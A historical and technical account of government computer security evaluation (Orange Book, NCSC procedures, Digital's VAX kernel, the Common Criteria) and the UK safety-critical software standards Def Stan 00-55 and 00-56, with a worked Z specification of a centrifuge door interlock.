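A kernel's rating doesn't automatically carry over to a new product, however. The NSA told buyers that an evaluation applied to a product with specific configuration options and, most likely, specific hardware, and that they should check the version themselves. A device that contains an A1 kernel may also contain new trusted software that nobody has examined. *GemSeal Guard* is a vendor's paper, and its strongest claim is about the kernel, which the NSA had evaluated in the network processor.

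The NSA also evaluated Gemini's plan for maintaining the rating as the product changed. This partly addressed Neumann's complaint that vendors are always several versions ahead of their evaluators. If the evaluators trust the vendor's procedure for making and checking changes, they don't need to start again with each release.

Boeing's product was a multilevel secure local-area network, or MLS LAN. Its engineers had to apply criteria written with time-sharing computers in mind to a network of separate machines. A kernel can check every access on a single computer because every access passes through it, but no single machine on a network handles every access, so each point of connection has to do part of the checking.

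In a simple design, the device connecting Reyes's computer to the network attaches the label "Secret" to everything she sends. The device at the other end reads the label and delivers the message only to a machine with a high enough level. If somebody on the network changes the label from "Secret" to "Unclassified", the system can fail even though both devices follow their rules. The trusted computing base therefore has to include whatever protects the labels in transit, as well as the devices that read them, and a proof about either device alone would not be enough.

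### A different definition of security

Networks were one reason for dissatisfaction with Bell–LaPadula, and covert channels were another. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI proposed an alternative called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For two levels, Secret and Unclassified, the condition is:

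    output(run(w), c) = output(run(purge(w)), c)

Here *w* is any sequence of commands from all the users, and run(*w*) is the state the system reaches after carrying them out. *purge* deletes every command issued by a Secret user. The equation requires that any command *c* from an Unclassified user produce the same output after *w* as after *purge*(*w*), so that Cole can't tell whether Reyes has done anything.

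Applied to the *signal* channel, the test looks like this:

    w        = Reyes's program creates "signal"
    purge(w) = (nothing)
    c        = Cole's program opens "signal"

    output(run(w), c)         = "access denied"
    output(run(purge(w)), c)  = "no such file"

The system fails the test because its outputs differ; it would pass if it gave the same message in both cases. In the Bell–LaPadula approach, finding covert channels was essentially a separate activity, done after the proof about the access rules. Noninterference makes the absence of these channels part of the definition of security, but it detects timing channels only if the specification counts response time as part of the output.

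Honeywell first used noninterference on a real system in LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel. LOCK put its reference monitor in a hardware unit called SIDEARM, which Honeywell designed to fit into various host computers. LOCK later became the Secure Network Server, and the Honeywell division responsible for it became the Secure Computing Corporation.

The new definition was stricter than the old one, and C. T. Sennett of the UK's Defence Research Agency complained in 1995 that it worsened the conflict between security and functionality. For example, if Reyes sends a different Secret message through the encryption device, the encrypted text on the network changes, and Cole can see the change even though he can't read the text. Strict noninterference forbids this, even though encryption is an ordinary and sensible way to protect secrets. A designer has to write in an exception, and the proof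 then shows that the system is secure only if the exception is safe.

### Digital's VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation nearly added a fifth name to the list. It conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981, and a feasibility study the next year was favourable. The company had a research prototype running by 1984, but external field tests didn't get fully under way until late 1989. Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

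The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, software that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine runs its own operating system as though it had the hardware to itself. Reyes could do her Secret work in one virtual machine while Cole used another. A Trojan horse in Reyes's machine could ruin her files or take over her operating system, but the monitor would still stop it from writing to Cole's machine. The monitor doesn't need to manage the files and programs inside each machine, so an entire conventional operating system can stay outside the trusted computing base.

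Digital organised the kernel in layers. Designers usually do this so that each layer relies only on those beneath it, which lets an analyst check the bottom layer first and rely on the result when checking the next. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012), co-written by Lipner, who had managed the group responsible for the project, discusses layering, access control and minimization, which means keeping unnecessary functions out of trusted code.

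A kernel can only be made so small when it must run a commercial computer. Digital's kernel was far larger than SCOMP's, and its planned formal specification would have needed roughly one line for every four statements of code. A specification that long leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

Digital cancelled the product without finishing the design proof that defined class A1. The class didn't require a code proof. Lipner said that the formal work and the development of the system never achieved "ideal coupling". This was a milder version of the trouble on Autodin II.

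The developers nevertheless described the kernel as "capable of receiving an A1 rating" and its field test as highly successful. The field test is good evidence that the kernel worked for the people who tried it. The rating claim is more speculative, since A1 depended on a specification that was still incomplete and on the judgement of evaluators. NSA warned buyers that a product could change during evaluation, drop out or fail.

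Lipner's explanation for the cancellation was commercial. He believed that there weren't enough buyers and that cancelling was a better decision than "living with an unprofitable offering". He gave MacKenzie and Pottinger several reasons:

- The VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive beside Digital's newest machines.
- To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the local-network technology, and potential users complained.
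- The kernel was a time-sharing system, and customers had largely moved to individual workstations.

Digital had plans to deal with all of these problems, but Lipner's group could not convince itself that sales would ever cover the cost. The developers also expected export controls to interfere with sales, even to close NATO allies.

Some of the people involved disagreed and thought there were enough potential users. Both views could be right. A fair number of organisations may have wanted an A1 system, while too few would have bought this one at a price that covered its cost. The complaints about Ethernet fit both accounts, since people don't usually complain about a missing feature in a product they have no interest in using. Lipner was responsible for the budget and had a decision to defend. His opponents had spent years building the kernel, and their evidence was about interest, which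 potential customers can express without committing to buy.

The proof alone doesn't explain the delay. The field test went ahead while the formal specification was still unfinished, so customers weren't waiting for the proof when the hardware went out of date. Most of the delay came between the prototype in 1984 and the field test in 1989, when Digital was turning a research system into a product and trying to meet A1's other demands. The formal work took skilled people and added to the cost, but the sources don't separate its share from the rest.

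The project would also have needed more time. Blacker's evaluation took five years. If Digital had begun a comparable evaluation in 1990, it would have received its rating in 1995, fourteen years after conceiving the product, for a kernel on hardware that was already old. Some of the evaluation could have overlapped with development, as it did on Blacker, but Digital would still have had to pay for the evaluation, the rest of the specification and the move to a newer VAX before knowing whether anyone would buy the product.

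## How evaluation and purchasing worked under the Orange Book

Vendors followed the same procedure to get a rating for an A1 kernel as for an ordinary operating system. The National Computer Security Center ran it with government staff and a few research contractors, and charged no fee. Vendors still spent heavily, because the centre expected them to produce most of the evidence.

### From application to listing

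The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988), a guide for vendors, describes the application procedure. A vendor first declared any foreign interests in the company. It then sent a proposal describing the company, the product and the market, including the number of installations it expected over five years and the government needs the product would meet. Officials could reject a product because the government had little use for it or because no evaluators were free. If they accepted it, the vendor and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding. The agency promised to advise the vendor and protect its trade secrets, and the vendor promised to provide the information needed to judge the product.

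Chokhani (1992), who worked on evaluations at Mitre, divided the rest of the process into four phases:

| Phase | Evaluators | Their work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary technical review | 2 to 3 | Visit the vendor and judge whether the architecture could reach the target class | Report of 20 to 40 pages |
| Vendor assistance | 3 to 5 | Advise on design choices while the vendor builds the product | Comments on the design and documents |
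| Design analysis | 5 to 8 | Take training from the vendor and study all the documents | Assessment of 100 to 200 pages |
| Formal evaluation | The design analysis team | Test the product and, at higher classes, read code and proofs | Final report, rating and listing |

The last phase began when the centre named the product and its target class in a public bulletin. By then the vendor had to have finalized the design and stopped developing that release. The evaluators wrote their own tests to add to the vendor's. For class B2 and above they also read the source code and planned attacks on the system, and for A1 they checked the proofs. A review board of security experts questioned the evaluators about their assessment, test plan and results before the centre awarded a rating. The centre then published a report and added the product to its Evaluated Products List.

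A rating applied to one release on specified hardware, so even a minor change meant a new evaluation. In 1987 the centre introduced a shorter process, the Ratings Maintenance Phase. Security analysts appointed by the vendor and trained by the centre reviewed every change between releases, extended the tests and defended their conclusions before the review board. At first the centre offered this only for classes C1 to B1. Vendors of B2 and A1 products, whose first evaluations took longest, still needed a new evaluation for each release.

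### Where the time went

The 1988 guide said that a team that had never seen the product should be able to reach the right conclusion from the vendor's documents alone. In the early years, a vendor whose documents or tests fell short fixed them during the evaluation, and the time this took counted as evaluation time.

*The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions* describes how the National Computer Security Center was screening products by about 1996. About five evaluators spent seven to ten days examining the documents and tests, usually at the vendor's site, before the centre accepted a product for evaluation. After that, a C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year, and higher classes took longer.

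That year doesn't include the vendor's own preparation, which was the larger job. Chokhani estimated that developing a trusted product took at least ten times as much time and money as evaluating it. Smith, in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, reports one vendor's informal estimate that a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s cost $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a roughly comparable evaluation under European criteria was $1 million. Since the centre charged nothing, the vendor presumably spent the money on documents, tests, travel, training for the evaluators and engineers' time answering their questions. The figure may also include changes to the product.

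The centre was also short of evaluators. Chokhani counted 16 evaluated products and another 30 somewhere in the process. His article appeared in 1992, but the counts match the position around 1990, when the centre was completing about four evaluations a year:

    30 products ÷ 4 a year = 7.5 years to clear the queue

The rate did rise later, but a vendor joining the queue in 1990 could not have counted on that.

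### Ratings that vendors did not expect

In 1984 the centre gave a C1 rating to RACF, an IBM package that added security controls to the company's MVS operating system. IBM had good reason to expect a C2 rating, because the first draft of the Orange Book had named RACF as an example of that class.

No published document explains the decision, but Lipner recalls that discussion at the time centred on a requirement called object reuse. When Reyes deletes a file, a simple operating system marks the disk space as free but leaves the contents there. If Cole then creates a new file in the same space, he may be able to read what Reyes deleted. A C2 system has to prevent this, for example by clearing the space before anyone else can use it. IBM's engineers thought this would slow the machine too much. A competing package, ACF2, included the control and earned C2 at about the same time.

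Lipner thinks IBM should have seen the problem from the text, so RACF is a poor example of evaluators inventing requirements. It does show how the criteria worked once people other than the drafters had to apply them. The drafters had worked together for years and had particular systems in mind, but they removed the examples before publication, so the evaluators had only the text to work from.

Some of the Orange Book's terms were vague. Class C2 required control over access to "named objects", with files and programs as examples. Evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether this covered the channels that running programs use to send each other messages. If it did, a vendor had to add permissions and audit records to every channel. They also argued about how far login and auditing rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up a tape. In March 1988 somebody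 wrote in the centre's online forum that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Design documents caused a longer dispute. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required little design documentation beyond the maker's "philosophy of protection", descriptions of the interfaces between modules and, at B1, an informal security model. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much fuller documents, saying they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Commercial vendors often had patchy or outdated documents, so they hired people to write new ones. According to Lipner, these served to satisfy the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

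The evaluators had a fair point, since they couldn't vouch for a system they didn't understand. But they raised the cost of meeting the lower classes after vendors had made their plans, and they did so without amending the criteria. One vendor's former employee said evaluators "made up" an interpretation whenever a system didn't work as they expected. His company's product controlled access in an unusual way, and the evaluators made the company build a tool to report users' rights in a form they could understand.

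The centre tried to make interpretation more orderly. Evaluators debated each question in one online forum and recorded decisions in another, so that later teams would apply the same decisions. The chief evaluator turned the consensus into official interpretations. By the mid-1990s vendors could comment on proposed interpretations, and the centre published a copy of the Orange Book with the current interpretations inserted.

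Lipner, who had worked for the vendor Digital, reports that vendors still found the process opaque and one-sided. Even Chokhani, writing as an evaluator, conceded that applying the criteria involved differences of judgement. For example, B2 systems had to be modular, but Chokhani doubted that anyone could measure modularity objectively or justify a pass mark for it.

### Endorsed tools and export controls

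Vendors seeking A1 also depended on the centre's list of endorsed verification tools, which a working group of formal methods specialists helped it choose. The list made sense because evaluators can't rely on a proof without some confidence in the tool that checked it. But a better tool was of little use to a vendor until the centre had endorsed it.

The tools had to be converted to Multics, which tied them to a system the centre itself was calling "a very old platform" by about 1996. Export controls on endorsed tools classed some automated theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment, so foreign researchers, who might have found faults or suggested improvements, could no longer use them freely.

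Steve Walker took his complaint about endorsement to NSA managers. He compared the tools to giant oak trees with vines growing up round them. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote him as saying of the agency's staff that "without actually advancing the technology at all, they basically submerged it".

Walker supported verification. In 1980 he made it the main technology his programme funded, and said that the spread of trusted systems depended on it more than on anything else. But his complaint is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show how far the tools would have come without endorsement. The System Development Corporation improved its endorsed tool during these years and used it on Blacker. Endorsement probably took effort away from a small field, but the tools were already slow and hard to use.

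The government also controlled exports of the finished systems at classes B3 and A1, because it didn't want foreigners to examine them in detail and because an adversary who used secure computers would be harder to spy on. Digital's developers called the rules "extremely onerous" and expected them to hurt foreign sales.

### Buyers and "C2 by '92"

Vendors might have accepted all this if the government had reliably bought the results. One person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which officials then "waived, watered down".

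Suppose a programme manager's tender specifies B3 and two firms bid. One offers a rated system that is several years old, costs more and doesn't support the office network. The other offers a fast new machine with no rating. The manager has a deadline and a budget, so he waives the requirement and buys the second machine. The first firm has paid for an evaluation and lost the sale, and other vendors will notice. With fewer sales, each rated system has to cost more, which makes the next waiver more likely.

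In the mid-1980s, IBM had a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers. It stopped marketing the product and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a company Walker had founded.

In July 1987 the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee set a lower target, with a policy that required agencies processing national security information to use class C2 systems. The centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". A C2 system needs individual logins, permissions and audit records, but no security labels, formal model or proofs.

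Lipner suggests that the change happened because the centre had very few highly rated products to offer and because its leaders had probably come to accept that mandatory access control was hard to use. A Naval Research Laboratory experiment had found a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model almost unusable.

The policy succeeded largely because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2. Government customers could hardly buy an unevaluated one, so officials didn't have to refuse products they wanted. Smith notes that the British government enforced its own rules on buying evaluated products, whereas the American government did not.

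Lipner found no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the centre shifted its attention to C2. Four of the seven products that Chokhani listed in formal evaluation were aiming for B2 or above, and he thought the trend was "unmistakably toward higher-level systems", but vendors had begun those projects years earlier.

### What the centre evaluated

Lipner's figures for completed Orange Book evaluations, year by year, are:

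| 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Over the whole period they divide by class as follows:

| C1 | C2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 28 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 76 |

Classes C2 and B1 make up 60 of the 76 evaluations, or 79 percent. More than a third of the evaluations finished in 1994 and 1995, two or three years after the slogan's 1992 deadline. We would expect roughly that delay if vendors responded to the policy and then waited in the queue for evaluation.

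The totals count evaluations, so they exceed the number of separate products. Digital, for example, had three versions of one secure operating system evaluated between 1994 and 1996. Smith calculated that an average of 38 percent of each year's evaluations since 1987 were repeats, although his figure includes evaluations under European criteria as well as the Orange Book.

Smith found 242 evaluations under all criteria from 1984 to 1999, less than a third of them under the Orange Book. Most of the rest used the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which several European governments had adopted. These governments let commercial laboratories do the evaluations, and the number of evaluations grew much faster there. Even American vendors increasingly had their products evaluated abroad.

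### The Common Criteria

The European criteria also separated security functions from assurance. The Orange Book combined them in a single scale, so a vendor who wanted the assurance of A1 had to supply all the security functions of B3.

A box that only passes files from an Unclassified network to a Secret one, never the other way, might have a fairly short design proof. But under the Orange Book it could not earn A1 as a complete system without features it has no use for, such as user-controlled permissions. SCOMP and Digital's kernel had all the required functions, and verifiers struggled with their size. Critics in Europe thought requiring all these functions was part of the reason even design proof was so difficult.

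Under ITSEC, the vendor wrote a security target listing the security functions it claimed for its product, and evaluators graded the assurance separately, from E0 to E6. The Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999, kept this separation, with assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. It also lets governments or industry groups publish protection profiles, which list the requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall.

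EAL7 is the nearest equivalent of class A1, although Smith warns that experts disagree about how the two scales correspond. Like A1, it requires formal verification of the design but no proof of the code. A maker of the one-way box could seek an EAL7 rating without adding anything to the box.

One of the people behind the Orange Book thought this freedom was a mistake. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that buyers would "pick and choose whatever you want" and "get hurt real bad". A programme manager who sees "EAL4" on a label has to read the security target to find out what the evaluators checked, whereas a manager could tell from a C2 rating alone which functions a product had.

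Separating the scales did not make high assurance common. Through the 1990s most evaluations reached only the equivalent of EAL3 or EAL4. Smith found that almost every system evaluated at a high level became a special-purpose product for the military or the intelligence agencies. Governments in the Common Criteria agreement generally accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2, although a group of European countries recognises higher levels among its members.

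The centre had stopped Orange Book evaluations by 2000. *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria* (Rothke, 2001) describes a mock wake that security specialists held for the book at a conference that December. Rothke doubted that American companies would care more about its successor, the Common Criteria, than they had about the book. Vendors did use the Common Criteria, though. *Trends in Security Product Evaluations* (Smith, 2007), which drew on more than 860 evaluations, found that the number of evaluated products had doubled between 2003 and 2005.

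But by the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding security holes in commercial products for a living, and evaluated products held up no better than others. Lipner reports that the governments involved eventually concluded that examining products in detail, which required extensive design documents, brought no benefit. They turned to narrow lists of security features, with tests for each. atsec, a company that evaluates products, put the share of evaluations using a protection profile at about half in 2012 and later at nearly three-quarters.

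In March 2014 the American body that had taken over the centre's role said that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and that it would limit evaluators to testing specified features.

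## What the 1991 UK standard required of a supplier

Unlike the Orange Book's ratings, Def Stan 00-55 was a condition of contracts, so the UK Ministry of Defence had to decide beforehand how much mathematics it could require contractors to do. Officials, suppliers and academics argued about this for about two years before the ministry issued the interim standard on 5 April 1991.

### Drafting and consultation

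The ministry already employed people who used mathematical methods. Its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern had developed tools for static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. One purpose was to find malicious code hidden in software. Jones and Thomas trace two commercial products, MALPAS and SPADE, to that research. SPADE later became SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada with its own checking tools. The laboratory also designed the VIPER microprocessor for "ultra-reliable systems" (Kershaw, 1987, *The VIPER Microprocessor*) and defined its architecture formally.

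Tierney's *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* places the origins of the two standards inside the ministry in the early 1980s. In *Safety Management*, Geary (1991), who worked in the ministry's Sea Systems Controllerate, dates the start of the work to 1986. That year the government advisory council ACARD publicly expressed concern about software in safety-critical uses, and the ministry began work on reducing the risk in its own equipment. Both dates can be right, since the Malvern researchers probably favoured mathematical methods well before a public report gave officials a reason to act. The report also reached readers abroad that November, when RISKS Digest (1986), an online forum on computer hazards moderated by Peter Neumann of SRI, carried one of its appendices.

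A draft of 00-55 existed by July 1988, and MPs began asking about it before the ministry released it for comment. On 11 April 1989 Bermingham asked whether the standard would make formal methods mandatory. The minister, Sainsbury, replied that consultation would settle how far it did so (Hansard 1989). Later that month Morley asked why the ministry was not waiting for the international standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) was preparing for civilian industry. Sainsbury answered that the ministry normally preferred international standards to its own, but that the IEC had started later (Hansard 1989). His officials were talking to the British members of the IEC's working group to keep the two texts as similar as possible.

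The draft that went out for consultation was dated May 1989. Sean Matthews, who worked in Edinburgh University's artificial intelligence department, saw a copy at the end of June and posted eleven points from it in RISKS Digest's *Volume 9 : Issue 1* (1989). He was typing from memory a day later, so some details may be wrong. Several of the rules restricted how programmers could write the software, and each would have made proof easier:

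| Rule in the draft, as Matthews recalled it | How it helps a proof |
|---|---|
| No memory allocation while the program runs | The program can't run out of memory partway through |
| No interrupts except a regular clock | No outside event can break in between two instructions |
| One processor, running one process | No other program can change a variable between a test and the action that depends on it |
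| No assembler (code written as individual machine instructions) | Everything the analysts read is in a language with a higher level of structure |
| No optimising compiler | The machine code stays closer to the text that the analysts read |
| A language with formally defined syntax and well-defined meaning | The analysts know exactly what each statement does |

The centrifuge door shows why these rules existed. The proof that *unlock* is safe assumed that nothing could start the motor between the program's test and the movement of the bolt. That assumption is true when there is only one process and there are no interrupts.

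The draft also required suppliers to specify all code formally and to check it with at least a rigorous mathematical argument. They had to deliver any full proof in machine-readable form so that someone else could check it.

### Objections to the draft

Matthews thought the programming rules were impractical. Without interrupts, a program has to poll, checking each input in turn. If a full cycle takes 20 milliseconds, a signal that arrives just after its turn waits that long, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers five metres while it waits. He thought nobody would build a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, under these rules.

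He probably overstated the problem with polling, because the draft allowed a regular clock, and a program run on every tick can read its inputs very often. The rule against distributed processing is harder to defend. Aircraft carry several flight computers so that one can fail without endangering the aircraft, and Matthews pointed out that proof methods for distributed systems already existed.

Matthews also found the draft vague about its central requirement, "formal methods", which it didn't describe in much detail. It didn't name an acceptable notation, and he asked whether a description in terms of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that theorists use, would qualify. Such a description would be perfectly formal but useless to an engineer. The draft also left gaps between the specification and the machine. It only required the compiler to conform strictly to international standards,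 and it didn't require proof of the processor, although VIPER was available.

Matthews liked the idea of formally specifying all safety-critical code and wanted it to spread to civilian industry. His main complaint was that the draft went "too fast and too soon". He feared that forcing verification on industry before it was ready would discredit the technique. He reported that this was the general view at Edinburgh, where many people were researching program verification.

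In a later answer recorded in Hansard, Alan Clark, another defence minister, said that NATO was using the drafts of 00-55 and its companion as source documents for its own guidelines. He also said that the ministry would consider the IEC's work before issuing the interim standards and would try to align future revisions with civilian standards.

The interim standard kept the requirement for formal methods, which Tierney's study says the dispute over the standards "largely revolved around". Bradley thought this requirement made the standard particularly significant for users of Z, a British specification notation. How much work it meant for suppliers depended heavily on how much of their software the ministry classed as safety-critical.

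### How Def Stan 00-56 decided what was safety-critical

*Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (Ministry of Defence, 1991) covered "all software used in Defence Equipment designated as Safety Critical", so someone had to make that designation before the standard applied. Geary explains that under existing military standards, engineers often had to recognise a system as hazardous before the rule requiring them to look for hazards applied. This works for explosives, which everyone knows are dangerous, but works badly for a computer that controls a valve.

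Def Stan 00-56 was the ministry's solution. Work on it began in early 1989, starting from a large defence contractor's existing procedures, and its interim version has the same date as the interim 00-55. Hazard analysts started with the whole system in its intended setting because, in Geary's view, software can't be dangerous by itself. They worked down from possible accidents to the functions that could cause them, and then to the components that carried out those functions. Each component inherited its classification from the function it served. At each level the analysts chose which parts needed closer study, since otherwise they could link almost anything to an accident.

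Froome (1994), in *Interim def stan 00–56*, considered the standard influential mainly for its approach to design faults. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will wear out, but software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever it meets an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. Geary adds that even the unit is hard to choose. Suppose that the centrifuge's interlock fails once in every 10,000 attempts to open the door during a run. If operators make two attempts a day for 250 days a year:

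    one machine:    500 attempts a year ÷ 10,000  =  one failure in 20 years
    100 machines:   50,000 attempts ÷ 10,000      =  five failures a year

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on whether the analyst counts failures per attempt, per machine or per year. For design faults, the companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, graded functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, according to how much the designers relied on each one for safety. Def Stan 00-55 applied to software at level 4, which counted as safety-critical.

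On the centrifuge, the analysts would record the hazard "door opens while the drum is turning" in a hazard log. An operator who reaches into the drum could die, so the software that controls the bolt belongs at the top level if nothing else holds the door shut. If the designers added a mechanical latch that the drum's rotation holds closed, the supplier could argue for a lower level, because the door would no longer depend on the software alone. The software that displays the remaining time has no effect on the bolt, so 00-55 would not apply to it if the designers kept it separate from the bolt software.

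The ministry tried the first draft on live projects. Geary admits that it had simplified safety classification too much, and he lists what the drafters changed:

- They refined the classification scheme and the rules for inheriting a classification.
- Branches of engineering with established safety rules could apply those rules in place of a deep analysis.
- The human operator counted as part of the system.
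- Analysts could weigh the dangers of a weapon against the dangers of not having it.

The last of these matters more in defence than elsewhere. A civilian machine can usually fail safe by stopping. A ship's close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, may injure a crew member if it fires by mistake, but everyone on board may die if it stops during an attack. Designing the gun to stop when it fails, as the civilian rule suggests, would therefore be more dangerous than designing it to keep working.

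Other projects adopted the standard quickly. Abate, Wilkinson and Richardson, of the ministry's Ordnance Board, advised on the safety of computer-aided control at the Royal Artillery range on South Uist while the ministry was still revising 00-56. In *Defence Standard 00-56*, Hales called its use "widespread", though he thought parts of the work needed better support, and he built a database for keeping hazard logs.

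### Plans and people

The requirements volume of 00-55 was only 42 pages long. A companion volume, the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)* (1991), gave guidance under matching headings. Those headings follow a project from tender to disposal, and fewer than a quarter concern specifying, designing, coding and proving. Many of the others concern management, including the quality of staff, subcontractors, safety reviews and the records a supplier had to keep.

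Once hazard analysis had identified the safety-critical software, the supplier wrote a safety plan. For the centrifuge, a useful plan would name the people responsible, the notation and tools they would use, and the evidence they would produce at each stage. The ministry could then object to a weak argument before the supplier had built anything that depended on it.

The standard separated three groups. The design team developed the software. A verification and validation team, independent of the designers, checked their work. An independent safety auditor examined whether both teams followed the plan.

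This arrangement partly answered Boyer and Moore's complaint about unrelated teams. Under 00-55 the formal specification was a stage of the design, and other people checked it afterwards. By contrast, the American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code for the protection system of the civilian nuclear reactor Sizewell B without a formal specification, and the British regulator then required formal verification. Jones and Thomas report that analysts had to translate the design documents into mathematics by hand before they could compare them with the code. This partial verification took from January 1989 to 1993, employed more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line.

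### Specifying the door in Z

Z was one of the two best-known British notations for this work. Jean-Raymond Abrial and colleagues developed it at Oxford around 1980, and IBM used it for parts of a large commercial product. It uses ordinary logic and set theory, arranged in boxes called schemas. A schema lists some variables above a line and what must be true of them below it. The state of the centrifuge looks like this:

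    YESNO ::= yes | no

    ┌─ Door ─────────────────────────────
    │  running, locked : YESNO
    ├────────────────────────────────────
    │  running = yes ⇒ locked = yes
    └────────────────────────────────────

The line at the bottom is the safety rule, which Z treats as an invariant of every *Door*. The starting state and the unlock operation are:

    ┌─ InitDoor ─────────────────────────
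    │  Door'
    ├────────────────────────────────────
    │  running' = no
    │  locked' = yes
    └────────────────────────────────────

    ┌─ Unlock ───────────────────────────
    │  ΔDoor
    ├────────────────────────────────────
    │  running = no  ⇒  locked' = no
    │  running = yes ⇒  locked' = locked
    │  running' = running
    └────────────────────────────────────

ΔDoor means "a *Door* before and a *Door* after". *Lock*, *Start* and *Stop* have schemas of the same form. The supplier has to prove five statements, in which • can be read as "such that" after ∃ ("there exists") and as a pause after ∀ ("for every"):

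    ∃ Door' • InitDoor
    ∀ Door • ∃ Door' • Unlock
    ∀ Door • ∃ Door' • Lock
    ∀ Door • ∃ Door' • Start
    ∀ Door • ∃ Door' • Stop

The first requires that a legal starting state exist. The others require that, from every legal state, each operation can reach another legal state.

These differ from the obligations in the induction proof about the same door, which showed that no operation breaks the safety rule. In Z an operation can't break the rule, because ΔDoor includes it in the definition of the state afterwards. A mistake therefore appears in a different place. Suppose the designer forgets the case where the machine is running:

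    ┌─ BadUnlock ────────────────────────
    │  ΔDoor
    ├────────────────────────────────────
    │  locked' = no
    │  running' = running
    └────────────────────────────────────

If the machine is running, the last line requires it to keep running. The invariant then requires the door to be locked, but the line above requires it to be unlocked. No state satisfies both, so the obligation for *BadUnlock* fails.

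A reader could easily miss this, because *Door* still contains the safety rule and the specification looks safe. By convention, though, a Z operation does not restrict the program when no legal result exists. A programmer could therefore implement *BadUnlock* by opening the bolt at any time and still follow the specification. Writing the specification in Z without discharging its proof obligations would not have ruled out the dangerous case.

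### Checking the specification with its users

The five proofs show that the specification makes sense. The supplier also had to check that it described what the ministry wanted. One method is animation, in which the engineers step through the operations with the customer, on paper or with a prototype:

    state:                  running = yes, locked = yes
    operator presses Stop:  running = no,  locked = yes
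    operator presses Unlock: running = no, locked = no

A centrifuge's drum keeps turning after the operator presses the button. The engineers can keep the formulas as they are if they redefine *running* as "the drum is turning" and have a speed sensor, instead of the button, trigger *Stop*. The proofs remain valid and now cover the drum's actual motion.

### Refining the design

Next, the supplier turned the specification into a design closer to a program, and had to show that each step preserved what came before. Suppose the designers replace the two variables with a single one called *mode*:

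    MODE ::= shut | ajar | spinning

| *mode* | *running* | *locked* |
|---|---|---|
| shut | no | yes |
| ajar | no | no |
| spinning | yes | yes |

This table is what Z users call a retrieve relation. It connects each state of the design to the state of the specification that it represents, and here it has the name *Match*. The design has no mode for a running machine with an unlocked door, so it can't even store the forbidden state. Its version of the unlock operation, *UnlockC*, is:

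    mode = spinning ⇒ mode' = spinning
    mode ≠ spinning ⇒ mode' = ajar

*Control* stands for the design's state and *InitControl* for its starting state, where *mode'* = shut. The standard rules for refinement in Z then give these obligations:

    Starting state:
      ∀ Control' • InitControl ⇒ (∃ Door' • InitDoor ∧ Match')

    Applicability, for each operation:
      ∀ Door; Control • pre Unlock ∧ Match ⇒ pre UnlockC

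    Correctness, for each operation:
      ∀ Door; Control; Control' •
        pre Unlock ∧ Match ∧ UnlockC ⇒ (∃ Door' • Match' ∧ Unlock)

*pre Unlock* means *Unlock* has a legal result from the current state. Applicability requires the design to work wherever the specification does. Correctness requires every result of the design to represent a result the specification allows. With four operations, there are 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 obligations.

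The correctness obligation for *Unlock* has three cases, one for each mode:

| *mode* before | *running*, *locked* before | *mode* after | *running'*, *locked'* after | Does *Unlock* allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | no, yes | ajar | no, no | Yes: the machine is stopped, so *locked'* must be no |
| ajar | no, no | ajar | no, no | Yes: for the same reason |
| spinning | yes, yes | spinning | yes, yes | Yes: the machine is running, so *locked'* must equal *locked* |

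In every row, *running'* equals *running*, as the last line of *Unlock* requires, and the final state satisfies the safety rule. The rows cover all the modes, so the obligation holds.

### Rigorous arguments and formal proofs

The 1991 standard used the term "formal arguments" for two grades of evidence. The table above is close to the lower grade, a rigorous argument, which gives the main steps so that a competent reader can see how to fill in the rest. The higher grade, a formal proof, writes out every step as a formula that follows from earlier ones by a stated rule of logic, so a program can check it using only those rules. A formal proof of the same obligation would take perhaps several dozen lines.

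The ministry regarded formal proof as stronger evidence, but it allowed rigorous arguments because full proofs would take so much of skilled staff's time. The draft had set the same minimum.

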